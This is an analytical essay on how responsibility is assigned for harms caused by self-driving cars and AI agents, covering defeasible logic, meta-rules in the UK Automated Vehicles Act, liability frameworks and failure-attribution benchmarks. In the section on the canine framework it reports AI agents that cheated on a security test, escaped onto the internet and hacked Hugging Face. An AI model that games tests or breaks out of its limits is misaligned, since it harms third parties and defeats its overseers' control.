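The argument is reasonably convincing that a machine's actions must depend on somebody's permission, but less convincing about whose. A passenger in a self-driving taxi chose the destination, but the taxi firm decided to put the car on the road and can take it off. Holding the passenger responsible closes the responsibility gap by blaming someone who could not inspect the software and may not have known there was anything to inspect.

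In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but no one deserves the punishment. One worry is that people may turn on a scapegoat. But in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

His argument is about choices in which every option wrongs someone. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor who decides may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years about the patient who died. People cope with such choices by telling themselves that nothing was lost, by handing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with it. Self-deception has obvious drawbacks, and handing over the decision usually just moves the burden to another person. A machine has no conscience to burden, so delegating to it could have fewer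 drawbacks. But the benefit disappears if everyone then looks for a human to hold responsible for the machine's choice, so society would have to accept that no one is responsible for it.

Danaher's argument covers fewer cases than the paper's title may suggest. The dirty cameras on the crewless ship involved no tragic choice, because cleaning them would have wronged nobody. It is also doubtful that the burden goes away, since the hospital chose to use the machine and someone chose how it ranks patients. The hospital may well be responsible for the gap itself under the recursive rule. Danaher can accept this without treating it as an objection, since creating the gap was the purpose. Families may disagree if they want to know why their relative did not get the ventilator, and a hospital could owe them an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

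Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap, either to close or to welcome. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Tigard holds that our existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with any moral gap new technology opens. Königs finds it unclear when gaps occur and why they would matter morally if they did. Critics answer that both underestimate how much advanced AI strains existing practices.

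Königs's second doubt is harder to dismiss. If everyone took proper care and the harm was nobody's fault, it is correct to blame nobody, as it is after a lightning strike. Strict liability or insurance can still compensate the victims without finding anyone at fault. The remaining concern is that firms will choose unpredictable machines because nobody has to answer for them. That is a reason to worry about particular gaps that someone profits from, but it would not apply to most of the gaps identified mathematically.

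### The same rule applied again

Every order of responsibility tests whether an agent could have guaranteed avoiding something. Only the thing to avoid changes, from the death of the fish to the first-order gap and then to the second-order gap. Moving up an order when the first one fails therefore reapplies the same rule instead of choosing a better one. In the notation of assignment rules, if *f* returns an empty set for a described case, the next step applies *f* again with "nobody is responsible for the deaths" as the occurrence to explain.

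The test is therefore fixed before the recursion starts. An empty third-order gap will not change the mind of someone who thinks negligence should decide the case. Under Chockler and Halpern's causal measure, there was never a gap, since every factory that dumped has a positive degree of responsibility for the deaths. Whether a case contains a gap depends on the rule, so finding no one responsible can be a reason to look further up the chain or to give up the rule.

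Braham and van Hees similarly separate the choice of general grounds for responsibility from the question of how an institution's procedures then distribute it. Their result concerns only the distribution and holds the grounds constant, as do the theorems on higher orders, diffusion and elected dictatorships. The designers of a shipping network could use these theorems to work out which procedures will leave nobody counterfactually responsible. They would need other arguments to decide whether the network's investigators should use counterfactual responsibility or ask who had the duty to clean the cameras.

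## Rules that decide which responsibility rule applies

Legal systems often use further rules to decide which of two competing rules governs a case. H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of such rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He distinguished *primary rules*, which tell people what they must or must not do, such as drive carefully or compensate those they injure, from *secondary rules*, which are about the primary rules.

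Hart imagined a community that had only primary rules. Its members could not settle doubts about what the rules were or deliberately change the rules, and nobody had the authority to decide whether someone had broken one. A *rule of recognition* addresses these doubts by stating what makes a rule valid, for example that Parliament enacted it. *Rules of change* give some people the power to make and repeal rules, and *rules of adjudication* give others the power to decide cases.

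A rule that selects between negligence and strict liability doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Hart's rule of recognition comes closest, because it can rank sources of law as well as identify them, for instance by putting statute above custom. But negligence and strict liability are usually both valid law already, and the selecting rule must determine which of them governs a particular accident. The concept of a *meta-rule*, a rule whose conclusion is that another rule applies, does not apply or takes priority, describes this more precisely. Statutes contain many meta-rules, usually in phrases such as "subject to section 48" or "this section does not apply if".

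### Conclusions that other rules can override

*Defeasible logic* deals with conclusions, such as legal ones, that hold unless something overrides them. A ship's operator may owe compensation on the facts a court first has, then owe nothing once the court learns how careful the operator was. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added.

*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) defines three kinds of rule and a relation that ranks them. A *strict rule* (→) is a rule in the classical sense, so its conclusion holds whenever its premises do. A *defeasible rule* (⇒) supports its conclusion unless there is contrary evidence. A *defeater* (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. The *superiority relation* (>) specifies which rule prevails when two conflict.

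Suppose an invented maritime code contains three defeasible rules:

- Harm: the ship caused harm ⇒ the operator pays
- Care: the operator took due care ⇒ the operator does not pay
- Cargo: the ship carried hazardous cargo ⇒ the operator pays

with Care > Harm and Cargo > Care. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the proof procedure as a series of attacks and counter-attacks. For a careful operator whose ship was carrying hazardous cargo, Harm gives an argument for paying. Care attacks that argument and is the stronger of the two. Cargo then attacks Care and is stronger again. Nothing attacks Cargo, so the operator pays. Harm never has to beat Care itself, because another rule on the same side does so. If the cargo had been grain, Care would have won and the operator would have paid nothing.

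If the code did not rank Cargo and Care, a careful operator with hazardous cargo would get no answer at all. The logic would support neither "pays" nor "does not pay", and would leave the matter open until someone supplied a priority. A defeater has a similar effect on purpose. The code might include

- Lost logs: the other party destroyed the ship's logs ⇝ the operator does not pay

Unless a stronger rule overrode it, this defeater would stop the court from concluding that the operator must pay, but it would not prove that the operator owes nothing.

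Lawyers use general conventions to rank conflicting rules. A higher source of law overrides a lower one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. These conventions can themselves conflict, as when an older specific rule contradicts a newer general one, and lawyers then need a further rule for ranking the conventions.

### Rules with other rules inside them

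So far the code's rules have been about operators and cargo. A meta-rule has a whole rule as part of its content. Let *N* be negligence and *S* strict liability:

- *N*: caused harm, lacked due care ⇒ pays
- *S*: caused harm ⇒ pays

A legislature that wanted strict liability for crewless ships and negligence for the rest could write:

- Ordinary: a ship caused harm ⇒ *N*
- Crewless: a crewless ship caused harm ⇒ *S*
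- Replace: a crewless ship caused harm ⇒ ¬*N*

with Replace > Ordinary. The symbol ¬*N* means that negligence is not in force for this case. It does not mean that the operator was careful or owes nothing. Reasoning then proceeds in two stages. The meta-rules determine which rules are in force, and those rules determine who pays.

*Deontic meta-rules* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) combined meta-rules of this kind with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Six years earlier, *Governing Governance* had reported that the defeasible deontic logics had not been extended to norms that govern other norms.

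Meta-rules can clash in more than one way. Ordinary and Replace clash openly, because one brings in *N* and the other removes it. A less obvious clash would occur if Replace did not exist. *N* as written above gives no answer for a careful operator, so it never contradicts *S*. But lawyers who speak of negligence usually mean that a careful party owes nothing, which needs a second rule:

- *N*′: took due care ⇒ does not pay

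The meta-rules that introduce *N*′ and *S* do not contradict each other, but *N*′ and *S* do when a careful operator causes harm. A drafter can refuse to have both in force, or accept both and wait to see whether such a case arises. Olivieri and colleagues define two versions of their logic, Simple Conflict and Cautious Conflict, to represent different types of conflict between rules.

Working out the answer takes little computing time at the first level. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) cites a paper titled "Propositional defeasible logic has linear complexity", which means that twice as many rules take about twice as long. Propositional rules contain no variables, so a rule about any two vehicles at any moment has to be copied for each pair and each moment. With one copy per pair per second, 100 vehicles over 60 seconds require 4,950 × 60 = 297,000 copies.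 For meta-rules, Olivieri and colleagues give algorithms that compute everything a set of rules supports, in both versions of the logic. They call the algorithms efficient, which in computer science usually means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An investigator with one crash and a few dozen rules would not notice the computing time in either case.

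### The Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains a nearly complete set of meta-rules for self-driving vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the driver of a conventional vehicle is responsible for following the rules of the road, even when driver assistance is switched on. The Act moves part of that responsibility away from the driver for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving.

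Each such vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a person or firm with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. Some vehicles do not need anyone on board who can drive. Others need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is engaged. The vehicle may issue a *transition demand*, which gives that person a set time, the *transition period*, to take over.

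Very little of this is in force yet. In the version of the Act revised to 12 June 2026, sections 46 to 52, which define the user-in-charge and grant the immunity, were still not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Some smaller parts have taken effect. Under amendments in force since 1 January 2026, the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts also cover software. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* gives 15 May 2026 as the start date for most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services. Restrictions on marketing a car as self-driving follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. No court has yet had to apply the Act's text to a crash, so the three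 crashes below are exercises in applying it.

Let *D* be the ordinary rule that a driver answers in criminal law for the way a vehicle is driven. In a simplified notation of our own making for the Act's provisions, the main meta-rules are:

- Default: someone brings a charge about the way a vehicle was driven ⇒ *D*
- Immunity (section 47(2)): the accused was the user-in-charge at the time of the act ⇒ ¬*D*
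- Carry-over (section 47(3)): the act results from something the vehicle did while the accused was the user-in-charge, and does not also result from careless driving by the accused afterwards ⇒ ¬*D*
- Expiry (section 48(1)): the vehicle issued a proper transition demand and the transition period has ended ⇒ ¬Immunity, ¬Carry-over
- Unsafe response (section 48(2)): the act results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with an unanswered demand ⇒ ¬Expiry

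Immunity and Carry-over take priority over Default. Each rule is in force unless another removes it. The immunity is a rule about *D*, Expiry is a rule about the immunity, and Unsafe response is a rule about Expiry.

Having every provision conclude either *D* or ¬*D*, with a list of priorities, would give the wrong result in some cases. The Act also removes the immunity from a user-in-charge who deliberately interferes with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to. Suppose such a person ignores a transition demand and the vehicle then responds unsafely. Section 48(2) removes Expiry, but the interference still removes the immunity, so *D* applies. If Unsafe response concluded ¬*D*, it would either restore the immunity despite the interference or conflict with the interference rule and require another priority.

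### Three crashes

A car is driving itself along a motorway with Priya, its user-in-charge, in the driving seat. The Act does not set the length of a transition period, so we will assume it is 10 seconds.

In the first crash, the car has issued no transition demand when it changes lane into a motorcyclist and kills him. Default brings in *D*, Immunity removes it, and nothing removes Immunity, so Priya has committed no offence through the way the car was driven.

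Priya may still have committed other offences. The Act does not count "the condition or qualifications of the driver" as part of the way a vehicle is driven, and section 49 otherwise treats a user-in-charge as the driver. So if Priya was drunk, she can still be charged with driving over the alcohol limit. But the immunity covers some serious offences, including causing death by careless driving while under the influence, because a separate provision classifies them as being about the way a vehicle is driven. The Act also creates an offence for a user-in-charge when the vehicle's state would obviously make using it dangerous. Priya could face life imprisonment if the car's cameras had been as dirty as the crewless ship's, this caused a death, and a competent and careful user would have seen the danger when engaging the feature.

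In the second crash, the car issues a transition demand because of roadworks ahead. Six seconds later, still driving itself, it hits a lorry that has braked. The transition period has not ended, so Expiry has no effect and Priya is still immune. Her immunity protects her at a dangerous moment. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that people who have not been driving are less aware of the road and less able to take back control safely. The Act therefore directs the government to require the vehicle to keep driving safely and legally throughout the period.

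Suppose instead that Priya takes the wheel after five seconds, when the car has already drifted across a lane marking, and she collides with the lorry a second later. She is controlling the car, so she is no longer its user-in-charge and Immunity does not cover her. Carry-over covers her if the collision results from the drift and she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to. If she panics and accelerates when such a driver would not, *D* applies.

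In the third crash, Priya has taken over in time and has been driving for half a minute when she hits a barrier while looking at her phone. Neither ground of immunity covers this, so *D* applies to her as it would to anyone.

The hardest cases arise when the period ends and nobody has taken over. If Priya slept through the demand, Expiry removes her immunity. This doesn't make her guilty of whatever the car did, because under section 49 the car's behaviour does not count as hers if she did not bring it about. A prosecutor would have to show that a driver commits an offence by doing nothing while the car slows and stops. If the car instead swerved across two lanes because it could not deal safely with her failure to respond, Unsafe response removes Expiry and her immunity returns.

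| Time of crash | Who was driving | Conditions met, besides Default | Does *D* apply to Priya? |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any demand | the car | Immunity | no |
| during the period | the car | Immunity | no |
| during the period, after the car drifted | Priya, carefully | Carry-over | no |
| after the period | Priya, carelessly | Expiry | yes |
| after the period, demand unanswered | the car, responding safely | Immunity, Expiry | yes |
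| after the period, demand unanswered | the car, responding unsafely | Immunity, Expiry, Unsafe response | no |

Writing the provisions out this way also exposes gaps that an ordinary reader would fill without noticing. Taken word for word, section 48(1) applies to any act after a transition demand has been issued and its period has ended, even if the demand was issued days earlier. A programmer has to add that the demand belongs to the current spell of automated driving. A less obvious problem arises when someone takes over after nine seconds and, despite driving carefully, crashes two seconds later because of what the car had done. Carry-over would have protected them if they had crashed at nine and a half seconds, but at eleven Expiry appears to remove that protection, although they answered the demand in time. A careful driver would still have a good defence to a charge of careless driving,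 so the immunity matters more for offences that don't require carelessness. A court might well read the section more narrowly.

### Proof, and what happens to the entity

The logic takes the facts as given, but in court someone must prove them. Priya must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If the car's records are missing, she may lose an immunity she is in fact entitled to. If she relies on Unsafe response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a formal version, each of these burdens becomes a default conclusion for when a fact is unknown. Two programmers who agree on every rule in the table could still get different answers for a car with damaged logs if they choose different defaults.

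Removing *D* does not pass Priya's criminal liability to the self-driving entity. In the first crash, the car committed a *traffic infraction*, which is something that would have been an offence if an individual had been in control. The test assumes that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so offences that require intention don't count. The government can then fine or otherwise sanction the entity, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. In the earlier notation for assignment rules, an entry for the entity replaces (driver, death, legal), with the infraction as the occurrence and a lighter form of legal responsibility.

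A parent of the motorcyclist might object that a death for which a human driver could have gone to prison now leads to a fine. The Department for Transport notes that existing offences such as corporate manslaughter left gaps, and the Act adds offences for firms that mislead the regulator about safety or withhold safety information from it. An honest firm whose car kills someone still faces only regulatory sanctions under this part of the Act. This fits the view that nobody deserves punishment for an unforeseeable error better than the view that a firm should bear the full cost of its activity.

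The Act also requires different officials to investigate the same crash for different purposes. The regulator investigates how and why the infraction happened and whether sanctions are appropriate. Separate inspectors of automated vehicle incidents look for causes to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. Their reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but may not express an opinion on it. Because the Act sets the purpose of each investigation, neither the regulator nor the inspectors have to decide which question is the right one to ask about the motorcyclist's death. This resolves the tension that led NHS England to avoid the word "cause".

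Other sections serve as Hart's remaining secondary rules. An authorisation takes effect when it enters a public register, which acts as a small rule of recognition for self-driving cars. Section 50 is a rule of change that lets the government alter how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge. Section 51 requires courts to read even later statutes as subject to the immunity unless a contrary intention is clear, which reverses the usual priority of later law. It also protects people from changes they could not have known about. If the government suspends the car's authorisation while Priya is asleep on a long journey, she keeps her immunity as long as she could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension.

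### Sorting AI agents by risk and ownership

The Act can be precise because it governs a single kind of machine that the government has inspected beforehand. Software agents that book travel, screen job applicants or write code vary too much for that, and several existing rules could apply to the same agent. A Mondaq article on US law lists agency law, product liability, negligence, contract and statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor of screening software on the theory that it acted as an "agent" of the employers who used it. If the court had viewed Workday only as the supplier of a tool, Workday could not have been held directly liable on that theory.

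Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes the "canine agentic framework", a test that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose for choosing among ways of assigning responsibility. It sorts AI systems by how risky they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. The framework comes from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently.

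| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | "fox", such as an open-source model with thousands of modified copies: mostly tolerated, with liability for malice or extreme carelessness |
| **High risk** | "pit bull", such as software that ranks emergency patients: closer regulation, and liability for hospitals or manufacturers | "wolf", such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents: kept away from anything dangerous |

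For wolves that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests making the system itself legally liable, as corporations are, and adding insurance pools or compensation funds. The scheme amounts to four meta-rules whose conditions never overlap, so they need no priorities. The hard part is deciding whether a system is high-risk and whether it has an owner.

The magazine's example of a wolf shows how hard the second decision can be. In July 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The magazine presents this as one version of the ownerless scenario, but names the company the agents came from in the same sentence. OpenAI was running the test and could have answered for it. On that reading the agents were pit bulls, and OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face as a dangerous dog's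 owner would compensate someone it bit. Treating them as wolves would instead point toward compensation funds or liability for the agents themselves. That would relieve OpenAI of liability, although it is the one party with both money and a connection to the harm.

The dispute can arise because the scheme defines ownership both by whether anybody can be held accountable and by how responsive a system is to its user, which the framework calls domestication. OpenAI's agents were traceable to a company but did not behave as it expected. Traceability seems the better test for compensation, since an owner whose dog has stopped obeying still owns the dog. Loss of control matters more for deciding what the system should be allowed near. The accountability test is also somewhat circular, since it asks whether someone can be held accountable in order to find out who should be. The scheme avoids this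 only if "owner" depends on something people can establish independently, such as who deployed the system or who pays for the computers it runs on.

Disputes about risk are less serious. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a share of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The magazine classes it as a low-risk Pomeranian, which is debatable because a worker could lose her job on that advice. Reclassifying it as a higher-risk pit bull would add regulation, but the city would be responsible either way. With an open-source model, both ownership and risk can change. It may have no single owner until a hospital installs a copy to rank patients, which makes the hospital the deployer and raises the risk. The scheme gives confusing answers unless it classifies each use of a model separately.

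### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Many rules apply only to someone who intended something, and a defendant may argue that no human intended what an AI agent did. Daniel Gervais and John Nay respond to this defence in a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, which lawyers at Jones Walker summarise in an article on Mondaq. They reply that courts infer intent from conduct, have never had to look inside a mind to find it, and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

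They separate *status*, whether something is a legal person, from *attribution*, how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and from *governance*, which covers liability, regulation and insurance. An AI system can therefore have no legal status while its conduct still counts, for legal purposes, as the intentional conduct of a developer, a deployer or a user. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat it that way for a particular legal purpose:

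- autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did
- goal persistence, or whether it kept pushing toward an objective past obstacles
- inducement of reliance, or whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional engagement
- opacity, or how far anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- deployment context, including high-risk settings and vulnerable users

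*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case in Florida about a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot, shows how these can point in different directions. The user's age and the allegations about the product's human-like features count toward treating the chatbot's conduct as intentional. The company could answer that a chatbot that replies to messages shows little initiative and pursues no objective past any obstacle. If the conduct is intentional, rules on deliberate wrongdoing come into play. If it is not, the family has to rely on rules such as those for defective products and negligence. In defeasible logic, this is a pair of opposed rules with no superiority between them:

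- Reliance: the makers designed the system to win a vulnerable user's trust ⇒ intentional
- Passivity: the system showed no initiative or persistence ⇒ not intentional

Neither conclusion follows until someone ranks the considerations, and the summary of the paper gives no weights for them. Miller's theory of remedial responsibility has the same problem, because it lists several kinds of connection without ranking them.

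The court in *Garcia* let several claims proceed on allegations about design, human-like features, foreseeability and the defendants' roles, without adopting a general doctrine of artificial intention. That supports Gervais and Nay's broader point that existing law can deal with such cases without making the machine a person. It also suggests that the classification will often be unnecessary, since a claimant who can prove a defective design doesn't need to prove intent.

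Opacity is the oddest of the five factors, because a court usually becomes less confident that a person's conduct was intentional when it is hard to explain. Counting an agent's opacity toward intent makes more sense as an incentive to keep records, since companies would have good reason not to keep them if that let them escape responsibility. On that view, the factor belongs with the rules on burden of proof, where the UK Act would put it.

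The two schemes treat OpenAI's agents in nearly opposite ways. To the magazine, their surprising behaviour makes them look like wolves. Under Gervais and Nay's factors, the same gap between instructions and conduct is a sign of initiative, and pushing past a test's limits is a sign of persistence, so both count toward treating the attack as intentional and attributing it to a human or a company. Gervais and Nay's answer is more useful to Hugging Face, which needs someone to claim against. Treating OpenAI as having intended an attack that surprised its staff is easier to accept as fair for compensation than for a criminal conviction, and the factors leave room for different answers under different doctrines.

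California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. As a meta-rule, it removes only that defence. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and the statute does not create strict liability or change how courts choose between negligence, product liability and agency law. Courts will find it easier to apply than either academic test, because whether a firm developed or used a system is usually a matter of record.

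Weinstock's proposal for digital "dog tags" would also record ownership. Each high-risk agent would carry standardised data identifying its owner, permissions and authority, much as the UK register identifies the entity behind each authorised car. A car is unlikely to leave the register while it is on the road, but an agent that writes new software could create another agent without a tag. The owners of untagged agents would be the hardest to trace, even though those agents most need a traceable owner.

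## How an autonomous agent could choose a rule

Laws such as the Automated Vehicles Act choose a rule before any particular crash. An autonomous agent facing a case that no law has settled would have to choose one itself, or recognise that it should not. Its reasoning could take six steps:

1. Establish the facts.
2. List the candidate rules.
3. Discard the inadmissible ones.
4. Choose among the rest.
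5. Report the assignment with its reasons.
6. Refer unclear cases to people.

This sequence combines methods that researchers developed separately for analysing crashes, debugging software, and making decisions when moral views conflict. The sequence itself is not a published procedure.

In a simple crash, a car completing a U-turn hits a motorcycle riding straight ahead in the lane the car is entering. An SUV in the same lane as the motorcycle is unharmed. A software agent has to recommend how the two sides should share the repair costs.

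### The facts of a crash

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated this crash and two others in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their program takes the ten seconds before a crash and divides the road into cells about the size of a vehicle. At each step, a vehicle can stop or move forward, forward left or forward right.

For every step and every group of vehicles, the program calculates how likely a crash would have been if that group had made its safest moves at that step. It assumes that the other vehicles do what they actually did at that step, and that all vehicles drive as safely as possible afterwards. It adds up these probabilities over all the steps, uses the Shapley value to divide the result among the vehicles, and rescales the shares to sum to 1.

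| Crash | Degree of responsibility | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| a car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | 1 for the car that hit the pedestrian, 0 for the other | 3.0 seconds |
| a car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle | ½ for the car, ½ for the motorcycle, 0 for the SUV | 88.5 seconds |
| an SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.6 seconds |

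The motorcycle gets half the responsibility, even though it was only riding along its lane, because of how the method treats time. Every move in the simulation succeeds, and everyone drives safely after the step in question, so only the step at which the crash became unavoidable can affect the scores. At that step, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the crash by stopping, just as either agent could have prevented the loss in the skipped test. The car's earlier decision to turn doesn't affect the scores, because everyone could still have stopped afterwards.

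Anyone who treats these scores as facts has therefore already accepted a rule. At this stage, the agent should take from the simulation only where each vehicle was and which moves would have avoided the crash. Even those findings depend on the model. The positions came from the simulator's own log, whereas a real investigator would have to estimate them from cameras. A motorcycle that brakes hard on a wet road may slide, so it may have had no safe move. Niu and colleagues explain why each score makes sense but do not compare the scores with human investigators' findings.

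Computing time also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. A faster version first looks for vehicles that could have lowered the risk by changing a single move on their own and divides responsibility only among them. Like marginal contribution, this shortcut misses both vehicles if both had to brake to prevent the crash.

### The facts of a failed task

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether written logs make it easier to reconstruct the failures of teams of language-model agents. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer real-world questions. Of these, 126 came from automatically generated teams and 58 from one hand-built system (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

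The benchmark defines the *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several, the benchmark counts the earliest. In 2025, the best of three methods identified the agent that made this error in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. Step accuracy fell to almost zero for the longest logs, which had up to 130 steps.

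Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on part of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). In the table, "short" logs come from the generated teams and average 9 steps, while "long" logs come from the hand-built system and average 29. GPT-4o's results are from 2025, and it did not have access to the correct answer to the question.

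| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

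The newer models' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long logs is one log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a specialised method that traces how an error spreads through later steps, then checks whether correcting it would have made the task succeed. The method beats the previous best step accuracy by 4.40 percentage points on short logs and by 3.45 points, or two logs out of 58, on long ones.

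These tools could help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to assign responsibility. Even Opus 5 names the wrong agent in about one long log in six, and no choice of rule can correct that. Identifying the wrong step also matters, because a rule that considers knowledge or alternatives depends on what the agent could see and do at that moment. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many long logs where the predicted step was more than 30 steps from the right one.

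Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations before they discussed them. *ReCast* (2026) uses a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, which avoids this problem by inserting a known error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then fails. Its 12,326 failures have more reliable labels, but each has only one planted error, so they are of little use for studying shared responsibility. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead collects expert labels from several perspectives for 289 cases, on the premise that a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation.

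Counting only the earliest decisive error is also an assignment rule. Applied to the skipped test, it makes A alone responsible, because A chose first. It is biased toward early errors, the opposite of the crash program's bias. If making the U-turn there was a mistake, Who&When's rule selects the decision to turn, while the crash program checks only the last chance to stop. An agent can avoid both biases by recording every decisive error, with its time and author, and then using the assignment rule to determine which ones matter.

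### Listing and discarding rules

The agent can now list rules to apply to the U-turn. A role rule holds the car fully responsible, because a driver making a U-turn has to give way. The Shapley value gives each side half the responsibility. Marginal contribution gives each side 1, since either could have prevented the crash. The agent could also consider counterfactual responsibility, the negligence measure and strict liability.

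Later steps cannot choose a rule that nobody listed. As a precaution, the agent can look for facts in the record that none of the listed rules uses. If the log shows that the car never signalled, and no listed rule depends on whether the car gave a warning, the list may be missing a rule.

The agent can then discard rules for several reasons. A meta-rule may already exclude one. Suppose that here the law excludes strict liability between two road users but leaves the rest open. The purpose of the assignment, which is to divide one repair bill, excludes marginal contribution, because its shares add up to 2, and counterfactual responsibility, because it names parties without giving them shares. Missing facts can also make a rule unusable. The negligence measure depends on what each side could see, and the motorcycle kept no record of that. The remaining rules are the role rule, which gives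 the car and the motorcycle shares of (1, 0), and the equal split, which gives them (½, ½).

The agent can also test rules against axioms, but if it requires too many, no rule may satisfy them all. Hiller and colleagues proved that no rule in a large class avoids both unavoidable responsibility and responsibility gaps, so an agent that ruled out both would discard the whole class. It would then have to drop one requirement, and logic alone cannot determine which. If the agent requires too few axioms, a bad rule remains and influences the final choice.

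### Choosing when unsure which rule is right

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), ask what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. They give each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If the theories' judgements are comparable, they recommend the option with the greatest *expected choiceworthiness*:

*EC*(option) = Σ credence(theory) × value of the option according to that theory

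Their subject is how to act, so applying this to responsibility rules is an extension of their work.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in the role rule and 0.4 in the equal split. The simplest compromise is to average the shares:

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (½, ½) = (0.8, 0.2)

This result fits neither rule. Under the role rule, the motorcyclist did nothing wrong and should pay nothing, while an equal split would have the car's owner pay less.

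Averaging the shares also differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness, which depends on how bad a wrong division is under each rule. If the badness equals the difference between the car's actual share and its share under the rule, the expected badness of (0.8, 0.2) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. The table compares this assumption with two others, and the lowest number in each column is best.

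| Shares (car, motorcycle) | Badness equals the error | Badness equals the error squared | As in the first column, but errors under the equal split count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.24 | **0.06** | 0.36 |
| (½, ½) | 0.30 | 0.15 | **0.30** |

Each assumption leads to a different choice, even though the credences are the same. Averaging is best when large errors are disproportionately bad. This is plausible for money, because unfairly paying a whole bill could ruin someone, while unfairly paying a small part of it is a nuisance. It is much less plausible for blame, because a 40% chance that the motorcyclist deserves half the blame is not a reason to blame them a little.

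In the last column, wrongly making one side pay everything counts as twice as serious under the equal split as any error does under the role rule, so the agent chooses the less likely rule. The two rules have no common unit for seriousness, which makes them difficult to compare and makes the factor of two a further moral judgement.

For theories that only rank options, *Moral Uncertainty* proposes a form of voting. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent weights each score by its credence in that theory and adds the results. Of the three divisions in the table, (1, 0) wins with 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Voting avoids comparing degrees of badness, but it gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one.

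The agent could instead follow the more likely rule, here the role rule. It would return (1, 0), which follows from at least one rule and is easy to explain. But this doesn't account for how serious an error would be, and it treats a credence of 0.51 almost like certainty. If the role rule is wrong, an agent used for a thousand similar crashes will also repeat the mistake in every one.

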